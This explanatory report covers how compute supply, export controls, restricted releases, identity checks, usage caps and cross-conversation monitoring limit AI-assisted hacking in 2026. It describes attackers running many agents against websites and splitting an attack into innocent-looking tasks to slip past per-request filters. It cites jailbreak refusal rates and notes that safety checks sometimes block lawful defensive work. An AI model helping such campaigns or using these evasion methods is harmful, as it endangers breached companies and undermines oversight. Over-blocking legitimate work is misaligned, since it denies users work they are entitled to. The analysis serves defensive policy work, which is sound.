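The supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Holden Karnofsky estimated in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10^30 operations and each copy used 10^14 operations a second, the same computing power could run about 300 million copies for a year. That training run is 10,000 times larger than California's threshold. The computing power for a run at the threshold could run only about 30,000 such copies for a year.

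Amodei's estimate of "millions" is for copies running at the same time on a large training cluster. The table applies Ord's hundredfold reduction to both estimates and to a smaller example based on Epoch AI's description of current practice. The example assumes a cluster of 50,000 chips divided into sets of 50, with 100 sessions on each set.

| Estimate | Copies | Copies if each uses 100 times the computing |
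|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million | Several million |
| Amodei | Millions | Tens of thousands |
| Example with 50,000 chips | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because they assume different clusters and different models. For many kinds of misuse the difference hardly matters. The Cairn hacker's agents worked on about 55 sites at once, far fewer than even the smallest number in the table. A chip shortage would affect such a criminal by raising the price of computing. If computing had cost a hundred times as much, the campaign would have cost $500,000, or $5,000 per breached company, and many of the break-ins would not have been worth the money.

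Ord concluded that open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous if they needed a lot of computing power to run, because users would have to pay for it themselves. In 2026 that cost has often been small. AISI's long runs cost little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and on the repair benchmark a cheap DeepSeek model given four attempts beat the best agent's single attempt.

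Falling prices also weaken the hundredfold reduction over time. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold each year. If the cost of running a model of fixed ability fell as fast, then after about three years and four months, a copy using a hundred times as much computing would cost no more to run than the original did.

Ord's argument holds up better for the most capable open models and the longest attacks. BOSSAI's operator ran altered models on local hardware and was short of computing power. An attacker who cannot safely use a commercial service has to own enough chips or find a way to rent them, which is much easier for a state than for one person.

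US export controls affect the number of copies more directly than the EU and Californian laws do. Since 2022 they have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which can be used to train models or to run them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but the government dropped it before it took effect.

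Such controls can limit a government that wants to run millions of agents, but they do much less against a criminal who needs 55. If one set of a few dozen chips can serve 100 sessions, the criminal needs only one set, which could be in any country.

### Who got the strongest models in 2026

In their main release decisions of 2026, companies responded to models' greater hacking skill by limiting how many people could use them. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This limited who had access, but not necessarily how many copies ran, since the organisations also received credits to run the model. The restriction rested on the assumption that letting a few vetted defenders run many copies was safer than letting everyone run a few.

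On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Far more people could now run copies. When the safeguards worked, they made those copies less capable at the tasks most useful to attackers, which in effect separated the two sources of danger, the number of copies and the capability of each.

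Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. A forced withdrawal leaves customers with no copies of the model, including those who use it for defence, while attackers can still run other models. The nineteen-day withdrawal was probably too short to have a measurable effect on attacks in either direction.

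In September, OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking. It sold Astra to the public but gave only a small group of testers its full hacking abilities. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Google went further at the end of that month and at first withheld all of Gemini 4 Argon from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

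OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula for repeated runs, someone making ten such requests would have a 59% chance of at least one answer from Astra and a 99.5% chance from Sol if each outcome were independent. The true figures are likely to be lower, because some requests probably fail every time and others usually succeed. Even so, a safeguard that judges every request separately is more likely to fail at least once as the number of requests grows, which is the main argument for also looking at who is asking and how often.

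### Safeguards aimed at numbers

Identity checks can show whether 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 people or to one, and they make it harder for a banned user to return. OpenAI already uses a version of these checks for defenders. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a programme in which users' access depends on how much OpenAI trusts them and what their work requires.

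These checks reduce privacy, because the company must collect and protect identity documents. They also tend to favour large, well-known organisations over independent researchers and small firms, although small firms may need the most help. OpenAI plans to reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries. An attacker can still gain control of a verified account, as the thefts from OpenCode's users showed.

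Usage limits would most directly restrict how many copies someone can run, but a limit low enough to stop an attacker would often stop ordinary customers first. The Cairn campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens in three weeks, or $240 a day. A company with 50 programmers who each used $5 worth a day would spend $250 a day. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to $20,000, so a strict limit could have blocked one of the year's best-known defensive searches without stopping the Cairn hacker.

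Limits make more sense for new or unverified accounts, or for particular activities. For example, a cap on how many outside websites an unverified user's agents may probe would have affected the Cairn campaign far more than it would a programmer. The company would have to inspect what the agents were doing to enforce the cap.

Monitoring across conversations and accounts can catch misuse that a filter on single requests misses. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 divided its attack into tasks that each looked innocent on their own. For Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations. It also widened the monitoring of users it considers high-risk and has the model refuse more of their requests.

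When attackers are rare, this kind of monitoring can flag many more innocent users than attackers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and 100 of them belong to serious attackers. A monitor that caught 95% of the attackers and wrongly flagged only one innocent account in 1,000 would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Human reviewers would then have to read many private conversations, including some between lawyers, journalists or doctors and the people they work for. Blocking flagged accounts automatically would avoid this review but shut out about 100 legitimate users for every attacker.

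OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on Astra will sometimes stop lawful work, including defensive security. The checks may also interrupt tasks with no obvious link to hacking, or agents that have simply been running for a long time. Legitimate users who run many long sessions will therefore probably be interrupted more often than those who ask an occasional question.

Monitoring also uses computing power, roughly 20% as much as the activity being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That figure applies to OpenAI's own training and testing, where monitors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Lighter monitoring of customers may use less. Because monitoring grows in proportion to use, a company that runs twice as many copies needs roughly twice as much computing power for monitoring. OpenAI aims to raise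 an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. At Hugging Face, more than 12 hours passed between the first malicious command and the agents' widest access, so an alert that fast would have given people time to intervene.

A single AI company cannot see an attacker who spreads the work across several companies' models. The Cairn hacker apparently used both Claude Code and DeepSeek. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, which would catch more campaigns, but a customer wrongly flagged by one company might then lose access to all of them.

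Cloud providers can see some of the remaining activity, because many people run open-weight models on rented chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train large models that could help with hacking. A rule about copies would instead have to cover running models, which is far more common than training and harder to recognise as dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to place security duties on services that host and run models, as well as on developers and users.

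Reporting based on size would catch only the largest operations. A campaign like Cairn's might fit on one set of chips, an ordinary rental for a cloud customer. To recognise it, the provider would have to inspect the customer's data or network traffic, and businesses rent private servers partly to avoid such inspection. Reporting sudden, very large rentals would be less intrusive and could reveal an operation on the scale of tens of thousands of agents. It could also help find stolen computing power if providers warned account holders about unexpected use.

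None of these measures works well against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. No company can cut off the attacker's access, count the runs or read the conversations, and the developer cannot recall the model. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to remain concentrated. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, about five months after Anthropic released the model that Kimi matched in AISI's tests.

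Restrictions on closed models can therefore delay wide access to a given level of skill, but probably not prevent it. A five-month delay is longer than the roughly 100 days it typically takes to repair a vulnerability and install the patch, so it would help protect software whose makers find the vulnerability early and whose users install updates. It would not help protect a device that nobody updates. Once a model's parameters are public, only the price and supply of chips limit how many copies people can run.
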